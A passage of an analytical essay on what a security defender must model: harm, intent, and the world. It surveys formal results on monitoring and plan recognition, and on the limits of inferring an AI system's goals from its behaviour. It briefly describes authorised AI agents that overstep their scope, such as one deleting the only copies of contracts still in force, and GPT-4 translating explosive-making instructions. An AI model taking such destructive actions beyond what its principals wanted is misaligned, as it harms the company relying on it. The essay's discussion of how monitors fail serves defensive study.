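In one of their examples, a program holds a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. One version of the program outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and nothing determines in advance which it will pick. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Another version always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. Yet every run of the leaky version is also a possible run of the safe one. If the secret and the output are both 1, a defender that sees only this run cannot tell which version produced it, however intelligent the defender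 is.

The defender can tell the versions apart if it can compare runs. For several definitions of secrecy, two runs are enough to expose a violation, which is why the seL4 confidentiality proof compares runs in pairs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if a rule's violations always show up in some fixed number of runs, k, the rule can be restated as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) applies a similar idea to systems in operation. Information about which runs the system can produce may let a monitor determine whether a rule holds in cases where it couldn't if it had to treat every behaviour as possible.

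To apply these rules, the defender needs a model of the system it is protecting. If the system is a program, its code provides that model. The model predicts what the program would output if the secret were different. It contains nothing about spies, their employers or what they might do with the secret.

The model has to cover more as the system grows, though. In the weekend upload, the system includes the company's staff as well as its computers. The useful comparison is between what the account did and what it would have done if its rightful owner had been using it, but nobody has code that specifies how the owner would behave.

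### What Cohen proved about viruses

A different kind of theorem seems to rule out detection altogether. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, called a program a virus if it can infect others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of it, perhaps in altered form. He proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses.

A perfect virus detector cannot exist, because an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus", so the detector is wrong either way. Cohen argued that detection by behaviour fails too. By his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Whether it does so depends on its input, so a detector would have to identify the dangerous inputs by their appearance.

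This supports premise 1, that some attacks escape every specification, because for any detection scheme somebody can write a virus that evades it. It does not support premise 4, because an attacker's program could contradict D just as easily even if D contained a complete model of every person and institution on Earth.

Cohen's result rules out only a detector that is right about every program. If D is allowed false alarms, it can call the contradictory program a virus, and the program then does nothing. Cohen considered accepting both false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses, and he noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it.

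A defender can also ask a narrower question, such as whether a program infects anything in its first million steps from a given starting state, and answer it by running the program for that many steps in an isolated copy of the machine. An attacker can evade this test by waiting. In one of Cohen's examples, the damage begins only when the year passes 1984, so a test in 1983 would not have revealed it.

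Designers can also restrict what programs can express. A mail system that can only display files cannot infect anything, although Cohen thought such limits impractical for people who write software. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well, even if none can work perfectly.

Even a perfect detector of infection would not show which infections are harmful. Cohen described a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses the programs it infects and might save more than half the space they take up. It infects programs in the same way as a virus that destroys files. To distinguish the two, the defender has to judge whether each virus leaves users better or worse off than they would have been without it.

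### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

That question is close to the definition of harm that most philosophers who write on the subject accept, which they call the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. It requires a causal model of how actions produce outcomes, a utility function U that scores how well off the person is, and a default action ā to compare with. If someone takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

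h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The probability is the chance that the default would have led to y*, given what did happen. The max term makes an outcome count only if the person would have been better off with it. To estimate harm before acting, one averages h over the possible outcomes.

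Suppose a company has 100 servers, and a fault will stop 50 of them if nobody does anything. Change A rescues 30 of the faulty servers and breaks none. Change B rescues all 50 but breaks 20 healthy ones. The default is to do nothing, and a server scores 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy servers that keep running | 50 | 30 |
| Healthy servers that break | 0 | 20 |
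| Faulty servers rescued | 30 | 50 |
| Faulty servers that stop anyway | 20 | 0 |
| **Running at the end** | **80** | **80** |
| **Harm** | **0** | **20** |

Both changes leave 80 servers running, 30 more than if nobody had acted. Richens and colleagues proved that this gain always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which here means 30 − 0 for change A and 50 − 20 for change B. Someone who counts only the servers running at the end will treat the changes as equally good, even though change B harmed customers by breaking 20 healthy servers.

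The example adapts a medical one from their paper. Half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, because half the patients it kills would have lived without it.

Trials alone cannot show which change does harm. Suppose the company has tested both changes on thousands of servers and knows only that 50% of servers run if left unchanged and 80% run after either change. A change harms a server that would have run untouched but now stops. Of every 100 servers changed, 20 stop, so the number harmed could be anywhere from 0, if all 20 had the fault, to 20, if none did. Changes A and B lie at opposite ends of this range. More trials of the same sort would not narrow it, because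 nobody can observe the same server both with and without the change.

A little extra information can narrow it a great deal. If a diagnostic test identifies the faulty servers beforehand, the company can see that change B broke only healthy servers.

### Objectives that use only what happened

Training on experience can replace this reasoning in some cases. After enough complaints about broken servers, developers could penalise change B, and a system that maximises the resulting score would then choose change A without modelling what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues proved that this approach cannot work in general.

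The paper calls an objective factual if its score, J(a, x, y), depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that occurred. According to the paper, all standard machine learning algorithms use factual objectives, and the definition also covers scores learned from human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if some other available action does at least as well on average and has lower expected harm. The theorem states that for any factual objective, there is some shift in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising that objective can lead to strictly harmful actions. This holds even if the system is retrained from scratch in the new conditions.

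In the server example, suppose the manufacturer updates the hardware in a way that swaps the effects of changes A and B. A now rescues all 50 faulty servers but breaks 20 healthy ones, while B rescues 30 and breaks none. Each change still leaves 80 servers running and 20 stopped. The figures used in the score are the same as before, so the system still chooses A, which is now the harmful change. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data have the same totals as the old.

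As a remedy, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the utility. An agent that maximises this adjusted score never takes a strictly harmful action, whatever the shift, as long as it calculates the harm from a correct causal model of its new environment.

The theorem assumes a single agent making a single decision, with no hidden factor influencing both the action and the outcome. There must also be at least three actions, including the default, such that for any two of them, the user prefers the best result of one to the worst result of the other. The theorem proves that a damaging shift exists but does not estimate how likely one is. It is relevant only to systems that sometimes depart from the default, because a system that always took the default action would do no harm by this definition. If the default were to do nothing, however, such a system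 would provide no defense.

The theorem concerns a system choosing its own actions, whereas a defender judges somebody else's, and this is the gap that matters most for the objection. But the server argument still applies to a defender. A classifier that receives only the action and the totals gets the same input before and after the hardware update, so it must give the same verdict both times and be wrong once. If it also receives the diagnostic readings, the inputs differ and it can be right both times. An extra observation can therefore partly replace a causal model, but only if somebody knows which observation to collect, and the builders don't know that for an unanticipated attack.

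### Protecting a short list of assets

A supporter of bounded services could reply that a defender doesn't need a general notion of harm, because its builders can list what it should protect, such as hospital power, drinking water and bank records, and define harm as damage to anything on the list. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leaves its definition open.

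A list of forbidden effects makes judging harm much easier. The defender no longer has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and because the list specifies effects, it also covers new methods of causing them. A hospital loses power at a definite moment, for example, so a rule against that is a safety property that a simple monitor can check.

By that moment, however, the attack has succeeded. To step in earlier, the defender must predict the loss of power from events that may look unrelated to it. Suppose somebody changes a water company's pumping schedule so that every pump starts at once and overloads the substation that also supplies the hospital. The list specifies the last event in this chain, and the defender has to work out the rest. The framework of Bengio and colleagues also requires this prediction, because the probability of harm in it depends on which theory of the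 world is true.

A bare list can also lead to wrong judgments about ordinary actions. Under a rule that no server may stop, change A would count as harmful because 20 servers stop after it, even though they would have stopped without it. A list of things that must keep working would miss the weekend theft.

### How small the causal model can be

If the defender needs a causal model, it may be small. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) proposed a definition of harm that would take too long to compute in a large model. They did not expect this to matter much in practice, because they thought the models needed to judge harm would have few variables, each with few possible values.

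Richens and colleagues' own application supports this view. They used a statistical model, built from randomised trials, that relates the daily dose of the drug aripiprazole to the reduction in a patient's symptoms. The model includes nothing about hospitals, drug companies or patients' wider goals. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with a heavy penalty on harm, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They report that a lower dose can cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

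*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) gives another example, software that helps an expert classify something by offering a set of likely answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. Under certain assumptions, developers can estimate or at least bound the average harm using existing data, then choose settings that keep it below a limit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly defines a harm rate as the proportion of individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average.

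These are good examples of bounded systems that take harm into account, but, as with seL4, researchers chose what to include before the system started work. A small model may be enough to judge harm, but choosing what to include in it can require much wider knowledge. After the hospital's power failure, an engineer could probably explain it with a diagram of half a dozen variables. Before the attack, those variables were a few among millions, and the defender had no diagram showing which ones to connect.

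Testing doesn't reliably show whether a defender has the right model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that observers cannot infer an AI system's own assessment of harm from its behaviour alone. In one of their examples, a medical system has learned how every treatment affects its patients. Doctors then use it for new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models are consistent with everything the system did before, but they lead to opposite treatment choices for the new patients. A defender could likewise pass every test its builders devised and still misjudge an attack that changed something the tests had kept constant.

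### Disputes over the baseline

Whether an action causes counterfactual harm always depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Suppose the baseline is change B because that is the company's usual response to the fault. Change A then harms the 20 faulty servers that B would have saved, and change B harms none. These verdicts are the reverse of the earlier ones, even though the servers behave exactly as before.

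Beckers and colleagues handle the baseline differently, counting an outcome as harmful only if it leaves the person both worse off than she could have been and below a default level of wellbeing. If the default is adequate service, a customer whose service drops from excellent to good is worse off but not harmed. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that whether an outcome counts as harmful depends heavily on the utility function and the default value. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and isn't practical for the kind of continuous model they used for the drug.

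The comparative account also gives implausible results in some cases. Suppose an intruder wipes a database at noon that a second intruder had already arranged to wipe at one o'clock. Without the first intruder, the owner would have kept the data for only one more hour, so on this account the first intruder did almost no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that such puzzles match familiar ones about causation, and that a more detailed causal analysis can resolve them.

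*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) raises the more basic objection that ranking options by counterfactual harm can lead a decision-maker in circles. Suppose three servers run at speeds 1, 2 and 3 under one setting, 2, 3 and 1 under another, and 3, 1 and 2 under a third. If harm means the number of servers that get slower, each move to the next setting slows one server and speeds up two, and after three moves the company is back at the first setting. The paper's alternative, interventionist harm, uses only average outcomes under each action, which trials can measure. But this definition would miss the difference between changes A and B in the earlier example, because averages over all 100 servers cannot distinguish them.

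The choice of baseline is partly a decision about what people are entitled to, so better prediction won't settle it. This slightly strengthens the case for bounded services, because a government or company can choose the baseline and give it to the defender as part of its task, just as it can supply the list of assets. In security the choice is often easy, because the natural baseline is what would happen if nobody attacked. The choice is harder when legitimate actions also leave people worse off, as when a firm cuts its prices and drives a rival out of business.

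### What the defender has to model

None of these results shows that the defender's model must be open-ended. The defender has to predict how an action affects whatever it is protecting, and what would happen without that action. In the secrecy example, the program's code is enough to make these predictions. For the servers, the defender needs to know which ones have the fault and how each change affects them. The hospital requires a broader model, because an attacker can cut its power through the grid, the water system or a member of staff, and the model has to include every route the attacker might use. A builder who omits a route can compensate by blocking more activity, as Schneider's stricter rules do, but only if the defender can still observe and stop what happens on that route.

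The weekend upload is even harder, because most of the damage comes after the files arrive. The company loses nothing if the recipient is a storage provider that cannot read them, but it may lose its business if the recipient can decrypt them and sells them to a competitor. To predict which will happen, the defender has to predict what somebody will choose to do.

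## Does it require a model of what the actor intends?

According to Premise 4, a defender must also model what the actor is trying to achieve, and the weekend upload makes this plausible. But some of the reasons a defender might want to know about intent matter much less to defence than others. Researchers have also found strict limits on what anyone can learn about intent by watching behaviour.

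### Intent as the reason for an action

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent by what would have changed the actor's choice. Roughly, an actor intends an outcome if the actor would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends the payment, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car but doesn't intend that, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

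In simplified form, an actor who follows policy π instead of an alternative π̂ intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. U is the actor's utility. The left side is what the actor expects from acting as it does, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got Y for free. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob and the risk of prison costs him 20. Lighting the fire is worth 80. Doing nothing with the payment guaranteed is worth 100, so the payment passes the test. Doing nothing with the car destroyed is worth 0, so the car fails. The payment and the car together would also reach 100, but the payment is enough alone, and the smallest-set condition excludes the car.

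The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to keep people from switching it off, because it would skip either step if somebody guaranteed that step's result. A defender who correctly infers that an intruder intends to get a password may therefore not know what the password is for.

The two definitions treat luck differently. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that picks videos to keep a viewer watching. It gets its best possible score when the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an actor intends the best outcome it considers possible, so the algorithm intends the viewer to fall asleep but doesn't intend ordinary watching, even though that is why it chose the videos. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the actor believes its choice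 can affect that outcome, so a burglar who hopes for a power cut does not intend one.

Even with a good definition of intention, the analyst's choice of model can change what an actor counts as intending. Suppose an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers and demands money to restore them. If the model has one variable for the computers and another for the patients, the intruder intends only the shutdown. If it treats the shutdown and the patients' suffering as a single event, the intruder intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same effect in a version of the trolley problem where a man's body stops the trolley, and they accept that intention depends on the model.

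### Prediction, accidents and blame

A defender could use knowledge of intent to predict the actor's next step, to tell an attack from an accident, or to decide whom to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame doesn't include intent at all. They start with δ, the amount by which an action made the bad outcome more likely than some alternative would have, and reduce it if the alternative would have cost the actor more:

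blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

where a larger N gives cost less weight. If a technician skips a check and so raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 21%, δ is 0.2. If the check would have cost 2 and N is 10, the blameworthiness is 0.16. The probabilities need not be the technician's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is driving safely, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by what he ought to have believed. Courts and employers can do this work after the event, so a defender doesn't need it while the attack is under way.

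A defender that inferred intent from motive and outcome would mistake some accidents for intentional acts. In an old philosophical example that both papers discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to run anybody over.

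Mistaking an accident for an attack, or the reverse, might not matter at first. A technician who deletes a database by accident and a saboteur who deletes it on purpose cause the same loss, so the defender should stop the command in either case. But the saboteur will then look for another way to delete the data, while the technician will probably help restore it. Telling attacks from accidents is useful mainly because it helps the defender predict what the actor will do next.

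Premise 4 is therefore too strong when the damage follows from the action itself. Alice doesn't need to know about Bob's insurance to call the fire brigade. The defender needs a model of intent when the damage depends on choices the actor hasn't made yet, or when the actor will respond to being stopped.

### Plan libraries

Plan recognition is the computer science term for inferring goals from actions. Early programs used a plan library, which lists possible goals and the steps that lead to each. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) applied the method to network intrusion. Its example library gives a hacker three possible goals: theft, vandalism and one labelled "info". The five steps for theft are scanning the system for weaknesses, breaking in, gaining full control, taking the data and removing the traces.

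The designers of most earlier programs assumed that every action would be observed, but a hacker will try to hide some. Geib and Goldman's program can infer hidden actions. Suppose it observes a break-in and then finds that somebody has deleted the event logs. According to the library, a scan must come before a break-in and a clean-up causes deleted logs, so the program infers that a scan and a clean-up took place. If it allows for up to three hidden actions, nine sequences fit the evidence. Two fit only theft and two fit only vandalism, and the program rates theft and vandalism as equally likely.

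The program chooses only among goals in its library. A hacker who breaks in to mine cryptocurrency on the company's processors, then deletes the logs, will look to it like a thief or a vandal. Bayes' rule shows why more evidence doesn't help. For a goal G and observations O,

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) × P(G′),

where the sum runs over every goal G′ on the list. A goal missing from the list has a prior probability P(G) of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the defender observes. The goals on the list still share a total of 100%, and the program can become almost certain of the wrong one.

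Its builders could add an entry for "some other goal", but they would then have to estimate how likely the observations are if the hacker has a goal nobody has thought of. Anomaly detectors need the same guess about unknown attacks for their background distribution.

### Recognizing goals without a library

In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), Ramírez and Geffner kept the list of goals but replaced the library of stored plans with a planner, a program that searches for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their second paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), extended the idea to probabilities. The method has four steps.

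1. The observer describes the starting situation, the available actions and their costs, and gives each goal on the list a prior probability.
2. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observed actions, and the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them.
3. The observer subtracts the second cost from the first. A low or negative difference means that someone with that goal had good reason to act as observed.
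4. The observer turns each difference into a likelihood and applies Bayes' rule.

The likelihood in step 4 is P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is the cost difference and β measures how strongly actors prefer lower-cost plans. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) notes that the method runs the planner twice for every goal.

Suppose an account connects to an old file server, and the observer considers two possible goals. Printing a report takes seven steps through the old server and three otherwise, a difference of 4. Reaching the payroll database takes four steps through the old server and six otherwise, a difference of −2. With β = 1, the likelihood of the connection is about 0.018 if the goal is printing and 0.88 if it is payroll. If one account in a hundred is after the payroll database, this single connection raises the probability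 that the account is after it from 1% to about 33%.

The planner can find the route through the old server even if nobody listed it as a method of attack. So a bounded program with a short list of goals can recognize some unanticipated attacks, as long as the attacker's goal is on the list.

But the planner can only combine actions that somebody has described to it. Before 2018, hardly anyone would have listed "make another program leak its secrets through a wrong guess by the processor" among a program's available actions, so a planner would not have found Spectre. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that the observer knows the full starting situation and that every action has a predictable effect. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) describes these assumptions as limiting, and more so when the observer is also assumed only to watch.

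Attackers can also exploit the assumption that actors prefer efficient plans. In the payroll example, a thief can avoid the old server by taking only two extra steps, which removes the evidence against him. The observer could lower β to allow for actors who waste effort, but then any route would be weaker evidence of the actor's goal.

### The weekend upload as a calculation

For the weekend upload, suppose that one large transfer in a thousand is a theft and the rest are legitimate migrations. About half of all thefts leave a trace like this one, but only 2% of migrations do. The probability of theft given the trace is then

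(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 2.4%.

An identical trace can thus be evidence of theft, because a theft is more likely to produce it than a legitimate transfer is. Here it makes theft about 24 times as probable as before, but still unlikely. A defender that cut off every such transfer would cut off about 40 legitimate ones for each theft it stopped.

The defender then looks for a change ticket, the form that staff file before a planned migration, and finds none. If 95% of thefts and 5% of migrations lack a ticket, the probability of theft rises to about 32%. Suppose the defender also calls the storage provider, and the provider has no record of the company as a customer. If that is true in 90% of thefts and 2% of migrations, the probability of theft rises to about 96%.

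| Evidence so far | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The trace | 2.4% |
| The trace and a missing ticket | 32% |
| The trace, a missing ticket and no customer record | 96% |

Most of the increase comes from facts outside the trace. Goldman, Geib and Miller included context in their model of plan recognition for similar reasons, since circumstances affect which plans people adopt. Checking for a ticket takes a database query and doesn't require modeling the thief's mind. The calculation does use a model of intent, but that model has only two goals and a few percentages.

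The percentages hold only while thieves behave as they did before. Suppose thieves learn about the tickets and start to forge them, so that only 10% of thefts lack one. A missing ticket would then raise the probability of theft from 2.4% to only about 5%, and a forged ticket would lower it. To keep the defence effective, somebody has to consider how thieves will respond to it, which takes a better model of thieves than the table contains.

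The calculation also covers only two goals. Someone might copy the files to alter them and later persuade the company to restore the altered version. If the recipient were a real storage provider with a real contract, the defender would grow more confident that nothing was wrong.

### Opposite goals that produce the same behaviour

Better data won't necessarily reveal what somebody wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. What the person does in each situation, their policy, is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and wants to recover R.

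Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy π is compatible with any reward function R, given a suitable planner p to turn the reward into behaviour. An employee who leaves a customer database open to the internet may be a loyal worker who plans badly or a saboteur who plans well. Observers usually settle such cases by preferring the simpler explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Every explanation (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the reverse and pursues it in reverse. Both produce the same behaviour, and the opposite is barely more complicated. The simplest explanations also include useless ones, such as a person who wants nothing and simply follows π.

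Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows the actor's whole policy and can predict every action perfectly. So a defender could, in principle, predict an attacker without knowing what he wants. In practice, nobody knows a stranger's whole policy, especially not what he would do in situations that have never occurred, and guessing his goal is one of the few ways to predict that.

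People guess at one another's intentions all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. Engineers can give a defender similar assumptions. The most useful is probably that attackers are fairly competent, since incompetent ones do less damage. But a saboteur who knows this can make his work look clumsy, for example by planting a security flaw that could pass for a typo.

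### Predicting an actor in a new situation

Bellot and colleagues assume that an observer knows an AI system's goal, that the system pursues this goal competently, and that it has learned exactly what each action does in its training environment. Even then, the observer may be unable to predict which action the system will choose in a new environment.

The earlier example of the medical system shows why. Suppose the two treatments are tablets and injections, patients have one of two levels of blood pressure, and the new patients' other drug holds theirs at the first level. The two rival models then make these predictions:

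| | Tablets work for | Injections work for |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

Only two in five of the original patients naturally had blood pressure at the first level. The system never observed how the other three in five would respond at that level, so the two models can disagree completely about them. An observer can only conclude that the system believes injections are somewhere between 40 percentage points worse than tablets and 80 points better. Since the system could believe either treatment is better, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

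The range is 120 points wide because the new situation was uncommon in training. If nine in ten of the original patients had been at the first level, the range would be only 20 points wide, and the observer could often predict the choice. Watching the system in several environments also helps. But if the observer knows that the patients have changed and doesn't know how, past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

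Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that observers provably cannot infer a system's view of the fairness and harm of its decisions from behaviour alone. Their theorems show, more specifically, that behaviour can never reveal that a system believes it is being unfair by their definition. Behaviour does set upper and lower limits on the harm a system believes its decisions cause, but not the exact figure, much as the server trials showed only that between 0 and 20 in every hundred servers were harmed.

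The assumption that the observer knows the goal is the more serious problem for a defender. If the system's real goal has no known relation to the one the observer has in mind, the observer can't use its past behaviour to predict what it will choose in the new environment. A patient attacker fits this description quite well. A contractor may do honest work for a year because he wants access to the payroll system, and his records will look the same as those of a contractor who wants only his wages.

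### Testing instead of watching

A defender learns more about an actor's intent by changing the situation than by only watching. Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intent into a test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the actor changes course. They apply it to a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had therefore not intended to get the coin, although it had collected one in every ordinary game.

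The company could try something similar at the weekend by telling the account's user that the new provider already has a complete copy of the archive. Someone carrying out a migration would stop, while a thief would have reason to continue. But a thief who suspected a test would stop too. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches the actor's real intent if the actor chooses the best available policy after every possible change and changes course only when it gains by doing so. A thief whose best policy is to fool the observer could meet both conditions, but he would be responding to the test as well as to the outcome it guarantees.

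The test can also mislead when nobody is trying to fool it. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text because it intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for.

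These tests are most practical for AI systems that a company runs itself, because engineers can repeat the same situation many times with one detail changed. They cannot do this with an intruder or with an AI agent on somebody else's computers. A defender that designs its own tests also has more agency, because it plans and chooses what to find out.

### Checking authority instead of intent

Banks check that a customer owns the account but don't usually ask why they want the money. A company can treat its files the same way, by asking who started the weekend transfer and whether that person had the authority to do it. These questions have definite answers that a bounded service can look up.

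In 2026, developers of AI models with advanced hacking skills adopted this approach in trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users cyber capabilities that the developers withhold from the public. Intent is especially hard to infer here because a request to find an exploitable flaw in a mail server looks the same from the owner's security team as from a criminal. Vetting lets the developer collect evidence before the request arrives. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is a criminal, and vetting turns away 95% of the criminals and 10% of everyone else. About one in 1,800 of the remaining users is then a criminal.

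This makes insiders harder to catch. If a vetted user then does something 25 times as common among criminals as among honest users, the probability that he is a criminal rises only to about 1.4%. An organisation that trusts its vetting will reasonably ignore this evidence, which helps a dishonest employee. Limiting what each person can do alone and requiring a second person's approval both reduce the damage without the defender having to judge anyone's motives. But some people need wide powers to do their jobs, and the defender still has to estimate their intent.

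When credentials are stolen, the defender only has to find out whether the account's owner is present, because anyone using the account without her permission is an intruder, whatever his purpose. A password is weak evidence of her presence, since it shows only that the user knows it. A physical key is better, and a phone call to the owner on a known number may be better still. But an intruder who takes over the owner's computer after she has logged in can get past the password and the key, and the call helps only if something has already made the defender suspicious.

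Authorized AI agents that exceed their scope, as some did in 2025 and 2026, pose a different problem. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill and gives it permission to delete old files. The agent deletes the only copies of contracts that are still in force. The company knows which agent acted and gave it permission to run every command, so the agent passes identity and permission checks. It also may not have intended any harm.

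To catch this mistake, the defender has to model what the company wanted when it asked for a smaller bill. This is easier than inferring an attacker's intentions, because the company isn't trying to hide its wishes and will answer questions. But it won't want to answer a question about every file, since it delegated the job to avoid that work. The defender therefore has to work out which deletions the company would object to, which requires some knowledge of contracts, tax records and what customers expect the company to keep.

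## How general must the defender's model be?

The proofs about the seL4 kernel rely on a model of one small program and the processor that runs it. Supervising an agent that deletes old files to save money takes some knowledge of contracts and tax. A defender that guards a hospital's power supply falls somewhere in between. It might need only a detailed model of the hospital, or a model of everything that could affect the hospital.

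Since the 1950s, researchers have proved theorems about what a successful controller must contain. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, which a defender may not meet, although people often cite these theorems as proof that competence requires a model of the world.

### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each outcome then appears at most once in a column, so a regulator choosing among R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. A defender with 12 responses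 to 60 attacks will face at least five different outcomes, so some attacks will succeed if only one outcome is acceptable.

The law concerns the number of responses a defender has and sets no requirement for its model. Some of the simplest defences also don't meet the law's condition. When a system refuses every request that isn't on its list of allowed requests, the outcome is the same whichever attack the request belonged to, so one response is enough for all of them. The law matters more where refusal does harm, as with a car's brakes or a power grid that has to keep running.

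### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome z always occurs. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem as a claim that the simplest of the regulators that minimise this entropy must be a homomorphic image of the system, which is a simplified copy in which several states of the system may correspond to a single state of the regulator. The original proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

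A simplified copy of a system can leave out everything about that system. Suppose a hospital's grid supply is sometimes up and sometimes down, and an engineer leaves the backup generator running all the time. The lights are always on, so the entropy of the outcome is zero, and no regulator could be simpler. By the theorem's standard, the generator is a model of the grid, although it does the same thing whatever the grid does. Disconnecting both supplies would also give an entropy of zero, because the lights would always be off.

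Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise a similar objection to the good regulator theorem, that the regulator's policy could be constant, and refer readers to a 2021 blog post by the researcher John Wentworth. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

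Wentworth's post, "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem", also proposes a repair to the theorem. His regulator observes some evidence about the system, stores a summary of it, and then learns which of many games it has to play. Suppose the games are so varied that any change in the probabilities the regulator assigns to the system's states would change its best move in at least one game. Then the smallest summary that allows perfect play is the full probability distribution over those states, given the evidence. The regulator therefore needs a model because its tasks vary. The hospital generator can do without a summary because it only ever plays one game.

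Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem differently. They count a regulator as successful if it keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensor readings. This result covers far more regulators than the original theorem, but it sets no minimum for how much a defender must know, because the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the generator as believing that the grid is either up or down, a belief it never needs to revise.

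### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a more exact result in control theory, the internal model principle, in the mid-1970s. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), under this principle any controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them.

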